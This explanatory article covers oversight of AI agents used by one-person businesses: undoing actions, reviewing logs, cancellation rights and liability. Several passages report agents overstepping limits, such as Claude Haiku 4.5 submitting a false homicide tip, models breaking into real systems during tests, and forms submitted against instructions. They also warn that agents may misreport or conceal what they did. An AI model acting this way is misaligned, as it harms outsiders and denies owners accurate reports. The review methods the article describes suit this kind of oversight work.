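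Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also cause it to repeat an action. If the owner restores it to a point before it paid a supplier, the agent no longer has a record of the payment and may send another. It may also pay twice if a payment succeeds but the reply is lost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the *UndoBench* test (2026), agents that simply retried after a lost reply duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another test, LIMBO, the leading models duplicated an unfinished or repeated request in 56% to 74% of cases.

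The usual remedy for duplicates is to attach a reference number to each request, so that the service ignores a second request with the same number. In LIMBO this cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. But an agent may word its second request differently, which would change any number calculated from the wording. The payment software should instead assign one number to the invoice and store it outside the agent's memory, so that a rewind can't erase it.

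Returning an agent to an earlier state often doesn't solve the problem, even when its actions had no outside effects. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed agent runs, and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. Almost none of these runs touched a shared or outside system. Restoring state would presumably be enough less often for an agent that pays suppliers and emails clients.

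Researchers have worked on undo for agents for several years, but it is still uncommon. According to *EvoUndo* (2026), the 2024 system GoEX let people check an agent's action after it ran, then either reverse it or rely on limits to the damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back, and even fewer could undo an outside effect such as a payment.

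### What undo costs

Storage is the most obvious cost and often the smallest. A freelancer with 20 gigabytes of work would need 460 gigabytes for 23 full copies, though backup software that saves only the changes needs much less. Soft deletion may also mean that cloud customers pay for longer. Akamai stops charging for a volume when the customer deletes it, but with soft deletion someone has to pay for the disk until the recovery period ends.

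Old copies also keep personal data that the owner meant to remove. If a client asks a bookkeeper to erase their records, the records may stay in the trash for 30 days and in monthly backups for a year. Restoring one of those backups would put the records back into the live system. The bookkeeper therefore needs a list of erasures to repeat after any restoration, and a longer undo window makes that list longer. Emptying the trash by hand removes the client's records from it sooner, but nothing else that was in the trash can then be restored from there.

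Working on copies slows the agent down because its changes wait until the owner reviews them. The owner must either approve each action that no copy can reverse or prevent the agent from taking it. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden by applying such a policy to recorded test runs. It would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without an approval request. Saving copies of private files beforehand would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because few of the agents' actions were simple changes to private files.

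Believing that actions can be undone may also make people careless. *Task-State Governance* (2026) warns of a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility" and proposes an undo screen that marks the steps it can't reverse. The evidence that people relax is indirect. Most practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, which is sensible when the protection is real. But an owner may lose data by relying on a 48-hour undo window instead of checking deletions, if the window doesn't cover the way the agent deletes.

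Owners can test whether a deletion can be undone by creating a worthless file or database, having the agent delete it the way it would delete a real one, and then trying to restore it without the agent's help. The deletion method matters because in early April 2026, Railway let users undo a database deletion made from its dashboard but not one made through its API.

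## What can review after the fact catch?

Undoing an action helps only if somebody notices the damage in time. Customers complain about a missing database within hours, but a supplier who was paid twice may not mention it. The owner finds that kind of mistake by going through the records afterwards. Reviewing records is also the established advice for firms with too few people to separate duties.

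### What auditors accept from small firms

*Staff Views* (2009) is guidance on smaller public companies from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors. Where duties overlap, it allows for the manager reviews that COSO recommends, including checks of reconciliations, which compare the firm's books with another record such as a bank statement. The auditor must then judge whether these reviews meet the same objectives as separate duties would.

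*PCAOB to Auditors* (2009) describes an employee who controls a locked storeroom and also keeps its stock records, and so could take parts and adjust the count. To catch this, another manager spot-checks the parts against both the stock records and the company's main ledger, which the software prevents the employee from changing. The auditor looks at some of the spot-checks and asks how the company resolved any discrepancies. In another example, a finance chief reviews bank reconciliations that a staff accountant prepared. If the auditor finds that review effective, she can do less testing of her own.

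In both examples the reviewer didn't do the original work. The PCAOB warns that a reconciliation may be ineffective if the person doing it also records the transactions or holds the assets. A sole trader who does everything fails this test, but one who hands payments and bookkeeping to an agent comes closer to passing if they still do the reconciling themselves. Reconciling is dull, so owners will be tempted to hand that over too, and the agent would then be checking its own work.

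Under the guidance, people outside the company can also help. A bookkeeper who is too slow to approve payments before they go out can still review last month's, because no payment has to wait for the review. The bookkeeper may question an invoice that fooled the owner.

For a one-person business, the review can be short. The owner compares the bank statement with the books, checks the payee list for new names and changed account numbers, and then examines exceptions, such as unusually large or repeated payments.

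### What the fraud figures show

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), provides the most widely used figures on such reviews. It covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss, $126,000, but the largest organisations lost nearly as much, $123,000.

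Where managers reviewed accounts and transactions, the median loss was $84,000 and detection took 10 months. Without such reviews, the figures were $186,000 and 18 months. Management review was in place at 41% of small organisations, compared with 79% of larger ones.

These figures don't show that review halves losses. ACFE asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated in a period of less than two years, so the survey leaves out undetected frauds and most small ones. A firm that never reviews its accounts may discover only the frauds that have grown too big to miss. That would raise the median loss among firms without review even if review prevented nothing.

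Firms that review their accounts also tend to be larger and probably have other safeguards. All 18 safeguards in the survey were associated with lower losses. Organisations with a code of conduct had a median loss 50% lower than those without one, close to the 55% difference for management review. The code alone is unlikely to have caused this difference.

The gap between small and large firms also changes from survey to survey. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2018), both had a median loss of $150,000 in the 2016 survey. Two years later, the median was $200,000 for small firms and $104,000 for larger ones. The shift seems more likely to come from a change in which cases examiners submitted than from a sudden change in how vulnerable small firms were.

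In the survey, tips revealed 43% of frauds, management review 13% and account reconciliation 5%. About a third of the tips came from customers and suppliers. A lone user has no employees to report fraud, but if an agent pays a forger, the real supplier will eventually ask for the money. That message should reach the user without passing through an inbox the agent manages.

An agent's honest mistakes should be easier to find than an employee's fraud. Only 11% of the frauds involved no attempt at concealment, whereas an agent that has misread an invoice usually has no reason to hide the error. A hijacked agent is more likely to conceal what it has done, as an embezzler would.

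### How many actions to check

An owner whose agent makes a dozen payments a week can look at all of them. If the agent takes 500 actions a month, the owner will probably check a sample. Suppose the owner checks a share *s* of the actions at random, and *k* of the actions are bad. Each bad action escapes the check with probability 1 − *s*, so the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

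| Share checked | 1 bad action | 5 bad actions | 10 bad actions | 40 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 98.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well for small errors that recur. If a shop owner's agent undercharges for delivery by £4 on 40 of the month's 500 actions, checking one action in ten will almost certainly turn up an example. The owner can then search for the rest and recover some of the £160, or at least stop the error.

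Checking a random 10% of the agent's actions is a poor way to catch a single large error. If the only bad action is a £2,400 payment on a forged invoice, the check has a 10% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the owner would have to check 95% of the actions.

The owner should therefore check every large payment and sample the rest. If 15 of the 500 actions are payments above £250, checking all 15 and a tenth of the others means looking at about 64 items. Those items are certain to include the forged invoice, and the chance of seeing a delivery error is almost unchanged.

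The formula assumes the owner recognises a bad action when they see it. There is little direct evidence on how well people audit an agent's log. The nearest comparison is probably the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects in finished code. If the shop owner recognised 39% of the bad actions in the sample, the chance of catching the delivery error would fall from 98.5% to 80%, and the chance of catching a single error from 10% to 4%.

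Even 80% may be too high, because the calculation counts each of the 40 errors as an independent chance to notice. An owner who has forgotten what delivery should cost will miss every one. If 39% of owners would recognise the error and the rest never would, the chance of noticing at least one is only 38%. A price list beside the log would probably help more than a bigger sample.

The random part of the check can also catch payments that an attacker has split to stay under £250. The agent shouldn't choose the sample. The reviewer can draw it using a spreadsheet's random-number function.

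### What makes a record reviewable

In one PCAOB example, managers rely on reports that the software vendor programmed and nobody in the company can alter. The auditor still checks that the data in the reports are complete and accurate. If managers review only exceptions, the auditor also checks the settings that define an exception. A lone user can make the same checks on an agent's log.

A separate service should copy each log entry to storage that the agent has no login for. This protects entries once they are copied, but the copies will still lack anything the agent's software failed to record.

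For payments, the bank already keeps a record that the agent can't change. Suppose an agent pays a supplier £600 twice because the bank's first reply never arrived. The agent's log may show one successful payment while the bank statement shows two, so the owner needs to compare them to catch the duplicate. The owner should also look for payments in the log that are missing from the statement, since those suppliers may still be waiting for their money.

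Matching records don't show that a payment was right. If the agent pays £2,400 to a forger, the log and the bank statement will still match. The owner is more likely to catch this by reviewing a list of new payees and changed account numbers alongside the original invoices.

Searching records after the fact can pick out a few incidents from a large number of records, but it misses any in records left out of the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 records found three incidents. It missed a set of records that also involved internet access, so Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from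 January 2026, only after finding that set in August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records, about 2%, to Claude for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A lone user can do the same on a much smaller scale, with a rule that lists new payees, deletions, changed permissions and messages to strangers. But the rule can't catch anything in an account the user forgot to include, such as an old online wallet that the agent can still use.

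The agent that did the work shouldn't write the summary, because it may be wrong about what it did. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before submitting a form. It submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. An agent with that mistaken belief might report that it had stopped in time.

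A spreadsheet can produce the totals and exceptions directly from the bank's records. A separate model can help explain unusual entries, but it may miss the same things the agent missed, and text planted in an invoice could mislead it too. The owner should be able to open the original record behind each line of the summary.

### The false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip described a sighting of someone "matching the description", but Search Engine Journal notes that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

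Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and the police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them.

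Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact. Here that was partly luck, because a spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator spent time on it.

For more than two months, Anthropic and the police website each had a record of the tip, but nobody had looked at either one and recognised the problem. A lone user's agent could leave similar records. Payments appear on a bank statement that the owner has some reason to read, but the only outside record of a submitted web form may be with a stranger, who can't reply if the contact fields were left blank.

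A reviewer who looked only for broken rules might also have missed the tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A list of everything the agent had sent to outsiders would have included the tip, and someone reading that list every Monday would have had a chance to catch it within a week.

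One widely reported incident can't show how long such mistakes usually go unnoticed. Anthropic also had far more records to search than any sole trader would. But a delay of 72 days is longer than any undo window a small business is likely to have, and some refund rights depend on reporting a payment promptly.

### Minutes a week and missed reviews

Suppose a web designer needs three minutes to open the bank account and the agent's log, and one minute to check each item. A typical week has three exceptions, and the designer also checks four other actions chosen at random.

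| How often the designer checks | Average minutes a week | Longest wait before a check |
|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 8 | 28 days |
| Weekly | 10 | 7 days |
| Daily | 28 | 1 day |

Checking weekly instead of every four weeks takes about two more minutes a week and, with a £300 daily limit, cuts the most the agent can spend between checks from £8,400 to £2,100. Checking daily takes another 18 minutes a week, mostly spent logging in. The designer could get much of the benefit of daily checks by checking weekly and having the bank send an immediate phone alert for any large payment.

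These times assume that nothing is wrong. Checking one suspicious invoice might take half an hour of phone calls. Sorting out a duplicate payment could take longer, though that time counts as fixing the mistake, not as review.

The bigger risk is that the designer stops checking. An approval prompt holds up the agent until somebody answers, but a missed review has no immediate effect. If the designer skips one weekly review in four at random, about one mistake in 16 will be followed by two skipped reviews in a row. But missed reviews are likely to cluster during a holiday or a rush of work, and the agent may also make the most payments during a rush.

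The designer can prevent this by releasing the agent's money only after each review. For example, the designer could top up the agent's prepaid card only after checking last week's transactions. If the designer is in hospital for three weeks, the agent can spend only what is left on the card, but some genuine bills may go unpaid.

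## Can a purchase made by an agent be cancelled by law?

A buyer who finds an unwanted purchase during a weekly review may have a cancellation right, which lets them withdraw from a purchase or contract within a set period without giving a reason. In the EU and the UK, this right covers most goods that consumers buy online, so they can use it to undo many of a shopping agent's mistakes. It rarely helps with travel or with anything a sole trader buys for work, and the main US rule doesn't cover ordinary online shopping.

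### Why buyers got a second chance

Legislators created these rights with door-to-door salespeople in mind. The law professor Jeff Sovern recounts in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) that England adopted a cooling-off law for hire purchase in 1964 and Michigan passed one a year later. Supporters argued that people couldn't walk out of their own homes to escape a sales pitch, had no other prices to compare, and would think more clearly after a few days alone.

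The recitals in the *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)* give another reason for a right to cancel online purchases, which is that distance buyers can't see the goods before they order. This reason fits agents well, since the user may not even have seen the web page.

A hold stops a payment before it leaves, while a cancellation right applies to a contract already made. By then the buyer has usually paid, and must notify the seller, return the goods and wait for a refund. Congress moved from the first approach to the second in 1968. The House had voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before a loan secured on someone's home, but the final law instead let most such borrowers cancel within three business days after signing.

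A 1970 proposal came closer to a second approval. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, wanted sales away from the seller's premises to bind buyers only if they later confirmed in writing. Under the laws that legislators passed, the sale stands if the buyer does nothing.

### The American and European rules

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* lets a buyer cancel a purchase of consumer goods or services until midnight on the third business day after the sale. It applies only when the seller personally solicits the sale and the buyer agrees to it away from the seller's place of business. Sales in the buyer's home must be for at least $25. *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) raised the minimum to $130 for other places, such as a rented hotel room. The rule doesn't cover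 an agent's orders from a website, because no salesperson solicits them in person.

EUR-Lex's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from contracts made at a distance or away from the seller's premises. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the date of the contract for services and downloads. If the seller fails to tell consumers about the right, they get up to 12 more months. UK regulations provide a similar right.

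The Directive excludes personalised goods, which the seller would struggle to sell to anyone else. It also excludes hotel rooms, car hire and leisure events booked for a particular date, because the seller has set aside capacity that may go unused. For digital content such as a download, the right ends once supply begins, provided the consumer agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged losing the right.

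Since 19 June 2026, online sellers must also provide a withdrawal function, usually a button, on the website or app where the consumer made the contract. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* explains that consumers previously often had to search for forms or draft emails. The new process has two steps, a withdrawal and a confirmation. Heywood's *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026* notes that the requirement applies to sellers anywhere in the world who target EU consumers. A one-person shop in Leeds that sells to customers in France must therefore provide the function.

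### Shoes, a flight and business software

Suppose an agent shopping online orders shoes in the wrong size, books a non-refundable flight for the wrong day, and downloads the wrong accounting software for its user's one-person business.

| Purchase | US Cooling-Off Rule | EU right of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes for the user | Not covered | Can be cancelled up to 14 days after delivery |
| Non-refundable flight | Not covered | Not covered |
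| Software for the business | Not covered | Not covered |

An EU consumer can return the shoes and get back the price and the standard delivery charge. In the United States, the user depends on the shop's returns policy, which may be just as generous. Neither would help if the agent had ordered shoes embroidered with the wrong name.

The flight falls outside the EU right because the Directive leaves passenger transport to other laws. The airline's terms or aviation rules may still let the user cancel. US rules, for example, have long required airlines to either hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours when the booking is made with the airline at least a week before departure. The user would have to notice the wrong date within a day.

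The sole trader can't cancel the software purchase because the Directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. Running the business alone makes no difference. For a purchase with mixed uses, such as a laptop, the recitals treat the buyer as a consumer if business use isn't the main purpose. If an agent enters a business name and tax number for a private purchase, the seller could dispute that the buyer is a consumer, so it helps to give the agent separate accounts for home and work.

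Even a private buyer might be unable to cancel the software purchase. Many checkouts have a box that the buyer ticks to agree to an immediate download and give up the right to withdraw. An agent trying to finish the job will probably tick it. The user can avoid this by requiring an approval prompt for downloads while letting the agent buy returnable goods without one.

### How often buyers cancel

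Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and it suggests few buyers use these rights. In 2010 Sovern's assistants called 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 answered questions. Of these, 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. More than a third of that group said customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said a tenth or more of their customers cancelled.

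About nine in ten of the businesses didn't take part, and those that did may have been more honest sellers with fewer regretful customers. They also reported their figures from memory. But two surveys for the FTC in 1981 likewise suggested that cancellations were rare. In one survey of more than 1,400 consumers, none of those who had bought from door-to-door or similar sellers reported using the rule. In the other, sales executives estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

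One likely reason is that the three-day period ends too soon. In the 1981 consumer survey, 82% of buyers said their goods arrived after it ended. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) reports Sovern's view that people often don't realise they want to cancel until it is too late. The EU avoids much of this problem for goods by starting the period at delivery, so the American figures probably understate how useful the EU right is.

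A delivered parcel alerts the user to a purchase even if the agent has archived the confirmation email. Services and subscriptions provide no such alert. If the user checks the bank statement every 30 days and the agent is equally likely to sign up on any day, the user will find only about 47% of unwanted subscriptions in time to use a 14-day cancellation right that starts with the contract.

A longer cooling-off period may not be enough if the buyer has to admit a mistake. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes 2009 Australian research in which people who had signed large contracts for poor educational software rarely cancelled within ten days. Sovern suggests that people grow attached to what they own and defend their own choices. In one experiment he cites, 89% of people given a mug refused to swap it for a chocolate bar, and 90% of those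 given the bar refused the mug. A user might find it easier to reject an agent's choice because they have no decision of their own to defend, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Telling buyers aloud about the right to cancel appears to help them use it. Among Sovern's sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. The sellers who mentioned it may have been more accommodating in other ways, so the spoken notice may not explain the whole gap. Buyers who use an agent could be even less aware of the right, because the agent may be the only one to read the seller's notice. The agent should send its user a message such as "You can return these shoes until 17 March", and a reminder a few days before the deadline.

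### Can a right that few people use still deter sellers?

A seller who expects cancellations has less reason to pressure people into buying. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern says that low use of the right to cancel could mean sellers now offer better deals, or that the right does no good. In his 2014 article, he leans towards the second explanation, reasoning that a seller who sees few cancellations has little to fear.

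That argument has a gap, because the overall cancellation rate doesn't show how many pressured buyers cancel. Suppose a seller earns £100 on each completed sale and loses £30 on each cancelled one. Pressuring reluctant customers into signing is profitable unless more than 77% of them cancel. Now suppose 2% of all buyers cancel, and all of them had been pressured. If the seller pressured only that 2%, the right to cancel is a strong deterrent. If the seller pressured half its customers, only 4% of those cancelled, and the right deters almost nothing.

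Officials in several states told the FTC that complaints about door-to-door sellers fell sharply after cooling-off laws passed. But in Michigan, which already had such a law, only 7 of 68 people who complained to the state consumer council had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. A better test would compare sales tactics in places that adopted the right to cancel at different times, using trained shoppers to record what sellers said.

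Europe's withdrawal button may allow a modern version of this test. Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported before the June deadline that Belgium had not yet put the requirement into national law. If some countries were late, researchers could send the same shopping agents to sites in early and late countries and count both cancellations and misleading offers. Sellers that introduced the button across Europe at once would make the comparison less clear.

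### Could the agent cancel for its user?

The Directive lets a consumer withdraw with any clear statement, and an agent that can fill in a checkout page can usually fill in a withdrawal form. The law is less clear on whether the seller must accept the agent's statement. In its 2023 *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, proposed a new paragraph requiring sellers to design their withdrawal function so that a consumer's digital assistant can use it. This is only a proposal, so if a site blocks automated visitors, the user may still have to press the withdrawal button.

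ELI also started from the principle that an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own. A contract the agent makes would therefore bind the user, who could still rely on the ordinary right to withdraw and any national rules on mistake. ELI decided against an extra grace period for agents' purchases because it would often overlap with the existing right. It preferred that users be notified shortly before a contract becomes binding and have a brief chance to stop it. That would help with the flight, which the user can't return later, but only if the user saw the notice in time.

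ELI adopted a full set of model rules for digital assistants in April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), and those rules concern consumers. A follow-up project, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, runs until March 2027 and includes contracts between businesses. It could give sole traders a standard cancellation clause to ask for, though sellers would have to agree to it.

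Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has focused on the companies that supply or use agents. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that an AI system handling refunds must respect customers' right to change their minds. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) suggests that a personal shopping agent should have to get confirmation for high-risk actions. Neither document gives buyers a special right to cancel when their own agent makes a mistake.

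The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act might make it easier to leave subscriptions. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends an easy way to cancel. Ending a subscription stops future charges but doesn't necessarily refund earlier ones, so an owner whose agent signed up by mistake would still do better to withdraw within the 14 days.

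Letting an agent cancel purchases is less risky than letting it buy, because the Directive requires refunds to go to the original means of payment unless the consumer expressly agrees otherwise. But a hijacked agent could agree to a voucher instead, or cancel something the user needs. An agent that misread the order may also not notice the mistake. The user should decide whether to cancel, and can leave the form and the return label to the agent.

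### What returns cost

The buyer normally pays the return postage unless the seller offers to pay or didn't mention the cost. The seller has 14 days to refund the money after hearing of the withdrawal, and can withhold the refund for goods until they arrive or the buyer proves they were posted. A user whose agent buys a €900 camera by mistake may be without the money for several weeks. The buyer also has to cover any loss of value from using goods more than a shop would allow, so anyone who wears shoes outdoors before returning them may get less back. A fake shop won't give a refund, so the user would have to dispute the payment.

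More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question on cost said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing. But those sellers had few cancellations, and contractors often hadn't started work when a customer cancelled. Online shops have to pay for postage and repacking, and agents could make returns much more common by ordering several sizes whenever the right size is unclear.

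Suppose a shop earns €20 on each pair of shoes a customer keeps and spends €8 on each pair they return. If an agent orders three pairs and returns two, the shop makes €4. If it orders four and returns three, the shop loses €4. Shops would then have to raise prices for everyone, stop offering free return postage, or try to block agents.

ELI's proposals would give consumers a right to use assistants but let sellers take proportionate steps against manipulative use, such as bots that place rapid orders for scarce items. It is less clear whether ordering four pairs of shoes to keep one counts as manipulative, since people do it without agents too. A user can avoid the problem by having the agent ask for a shoe size before it orders.

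## Who bears the loss when a lone user's agent goes wrong?

When an owner can't cancel a purchase or get a payment back, the loss may fall on the owner, the bank, the seller or the company that supplies the agent. Few of the rules that decide this mention AI agents. Legislators wrote most of them with thieves, employees and relatives in mind, and lawyers disagree about how they apply to software. American business accounts get some of the weakest protection, as one small firm learned after it declined to use a second approver.

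### The firm that declined dual control

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until their property purchases were complete. In November 2009 a business partner warned it about criminals who used viruses to steal bank logins and send money abroad. Jim Payne, a director of the firm, asked its bank, BancorpSouth, whether it could limit transfers to foreign banks. The bank said it couldn't block only foreign transfers and again recommended dual control. Payne declined because a colleague was often alone in the office. The firm signed a waiver and also turned down a daily limit on transfers.

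An employee later fell for a fraudulent email, and their computer was infected with a virus. The virus gave an attacker the employee's login and let the attacker imitate the employee's computer. On 17 March 2010 the attacker ordered a transfer of $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus, and BancorpSouth sent it. Nobody recovered the money, so Choice sued the bank.

The Eighth Circuit decided the case under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted and which governs business transfers. A bank normally bears the loss from a payment order that its customer didn't authorise. It can shift that loss to the customer by showing that:

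1. it and the customer had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure,
2. it accepted the order in good faith, and
3. it followed the procedure and any written instructions from the customer.

A commercially reasonable procedure doesn't have to be the best one available. A court considers the customer's wishes and circumstances, the payments it usually makes, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A procedure that the customer refused also counts in the bank's favor if the customer agreed in writing to be bound without it. Dual control and daily limits therefore counted in BancorpSouth's favor, although Choice had never used them.

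Choice argued that someone at the bank should have reviewed the order because its memo line read "invoice:equipment", an odd purchase for a firm that handles property sales. The court replied that the bank's staff couldn't be expected to remember what business each of 400,000 customers was in. It left the whole loss with Choice and also allowed the bank to seek its legal fees from Choice.

### What a business of one could argue

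The court also rejected Choice's argument that it had too few staff, but its reasons don't apply to a sole trader. Choice had two full-time employees who could use the banking website, so one could have entered a payment in the morning and the other could have approved it in the afternoon. If that was too slow, the firm could have authorised more of its staff.

A sole trader never has a second employee. Because the court must consider circumstances the bank knows about, the trader could argue that dual control was never suitable and that the bank should have offered something else. The bank might answer that the owner could have named an outside bookkeeper as the second approver. Its answer would be stronger if the owner had refused a daily limit, which doesn't require a second person. A $10,000 limit, the example in the ruling, would have blocked the $440,000 order, and thieves sending smaller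 amounts would have needed 44 days to take as much.

An owner who works alone should tell the bank so in writing, ask what it can offer in place of a second approver, and accept a limit. An owner who signs a waiver without asking for alternatives gives the bank the evidence it needs to make the owner bear the loss.

Customers sometimes win. Krebs on Security (2013) contrasts Choice, which had refused a good safeguard, with Patco, a Maine construction firm that successfully sued its bank after thieves took $588,000 in 2009. In *Patco Construction Co. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit ruled that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable. The bank asked security questions for every payment above $1, which gave a virus many chances to record the answers. Its software also flagged the fraudulent payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings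 or told Patco.

Even dual control fails if one person's login can change the other's. Krebs on Security describes a theft of $415,000 from Bullitt County, Kentucky, where the treasurer started payments and a judge approved them. The treasurer's login also controlled the account settings, so thieves who had taken over the treasurer's computer redirected the alerts and reset the judge's password. An agent with an administrator's login could bypass dual control between an owner and a bookkeeper in the same way.

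In all three cases a thief used someone else's login. An owner whose own agent orders the wrong payment is in a weaker position, because the bank can say that the owner gave the agent access. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, a bank that follows a reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold the customer to a payment even if it was unauthorised. An agent that logs in properly will pass that procedure.

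### Personal bank accounts in the United States

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers accounts opened mainly for personal or household use, so it does not cover a freelancer's business account. Benton explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2025) how the customer's share of a loss depends on when they report it.

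| When the customer tells the bank about a lost or stolen card or login | Most the customer pays |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows the problem | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for earlier payments, plus all later payments that a report in time would have prevented |

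If no card or login was lost or stolen, the customer owes nothing for unauthorised payments made up to 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing one. Suppose someone uses an account number to take $300 on the fifth of every month, starting in March, and the bank sends that statement on 31 March. A customer who reports this on 10 May loses nothing, but one who waits until 10 September can lose the four payments from June to September, or $1,200.

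A weekly or monthly review easily meets the 60-day deadline. The bank can't make the customer bear more of the loss for carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a card, and it must allow extra time for a hospital stay or a long trip. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

These limits apply only to unauthorised payments. A payment is unauthorised only if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. The definition also excludes payments by anyone the customer gave access to, even if that person exceeded their authority. If a man lends his nephew a debit card to buy $50 of groceries and the nephew spends $500, the man normally bears the loss.

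### Is an agent like the nephew?

Goodwin writes that someone who gives their login to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows, and it regards disputes between users and banks as largely settled. The bankers' association is less sure, and asks whether giving an agent access triggers the exclusion at all and what happens if an attacker takes over the agent. A representative of another banking group told Congress in June 2026 that such questions were only beginning to get attention, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Bank Policy Institute* (2026).

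The user's best textual argument is that the exclusion refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, adds that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

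Winning that argument might not help the user. If the agent is only a tool, a bank can say that the user started the payment, in which case it wasn't unauthorised. The bank could also say that the user gave access to the company that runs the agent, and a company does count as a person.

The user has a better case if an attacker's hidden instructions made the agent pay, because the attacker caused the payment and the user never gave the attacker access. The exclusion also doesn't protect a bank when someone obtained the access by fraud or robbery. The bank could still reply that the payment came from an agent the user had given access, so this too is unsettled.

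Keeping the goods weakens a customer's claim when they dispute an agent's purchase. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability the AI Bought That Not Me* (2026) notes that the customer would have to show they received no benefit from it. Someone whose agent orders far too much of a product is better off contacting the bank before using any of it.

The user can limit further losses by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission to pay. The exclusion doesn't apply to payments the agent makes after that notice. Telling the agent to stop or cancelling its subscription doesn't notify the bank.

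### Why a credit card may be safer

US credit card rules limit the customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. They don't count a purchase as unauthorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But cardholders can dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, which gives them a second way to challenge an agent's mistake. The $50 limit also applies to business credit cards. The statutory right to dispute goods covers only consumer credit, although the card networks' own rules may help a business.

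The seller usually pays when a cardholder wins such a dispute. A one-person shop can lose money because of a customer's agent, and too many disputes can lead to penalties or the loss of its card service. Goodwin notes that large sellers may be able to pass this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

Some banks want to settle who bears the loss by telling customers that letting an agent use a card is like giving it to a relative or friend, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. JPMorgan Chase has gone further and blocks agents that customers have given their card details. Executives at other large banks doubt their banks could reliably detect agents.

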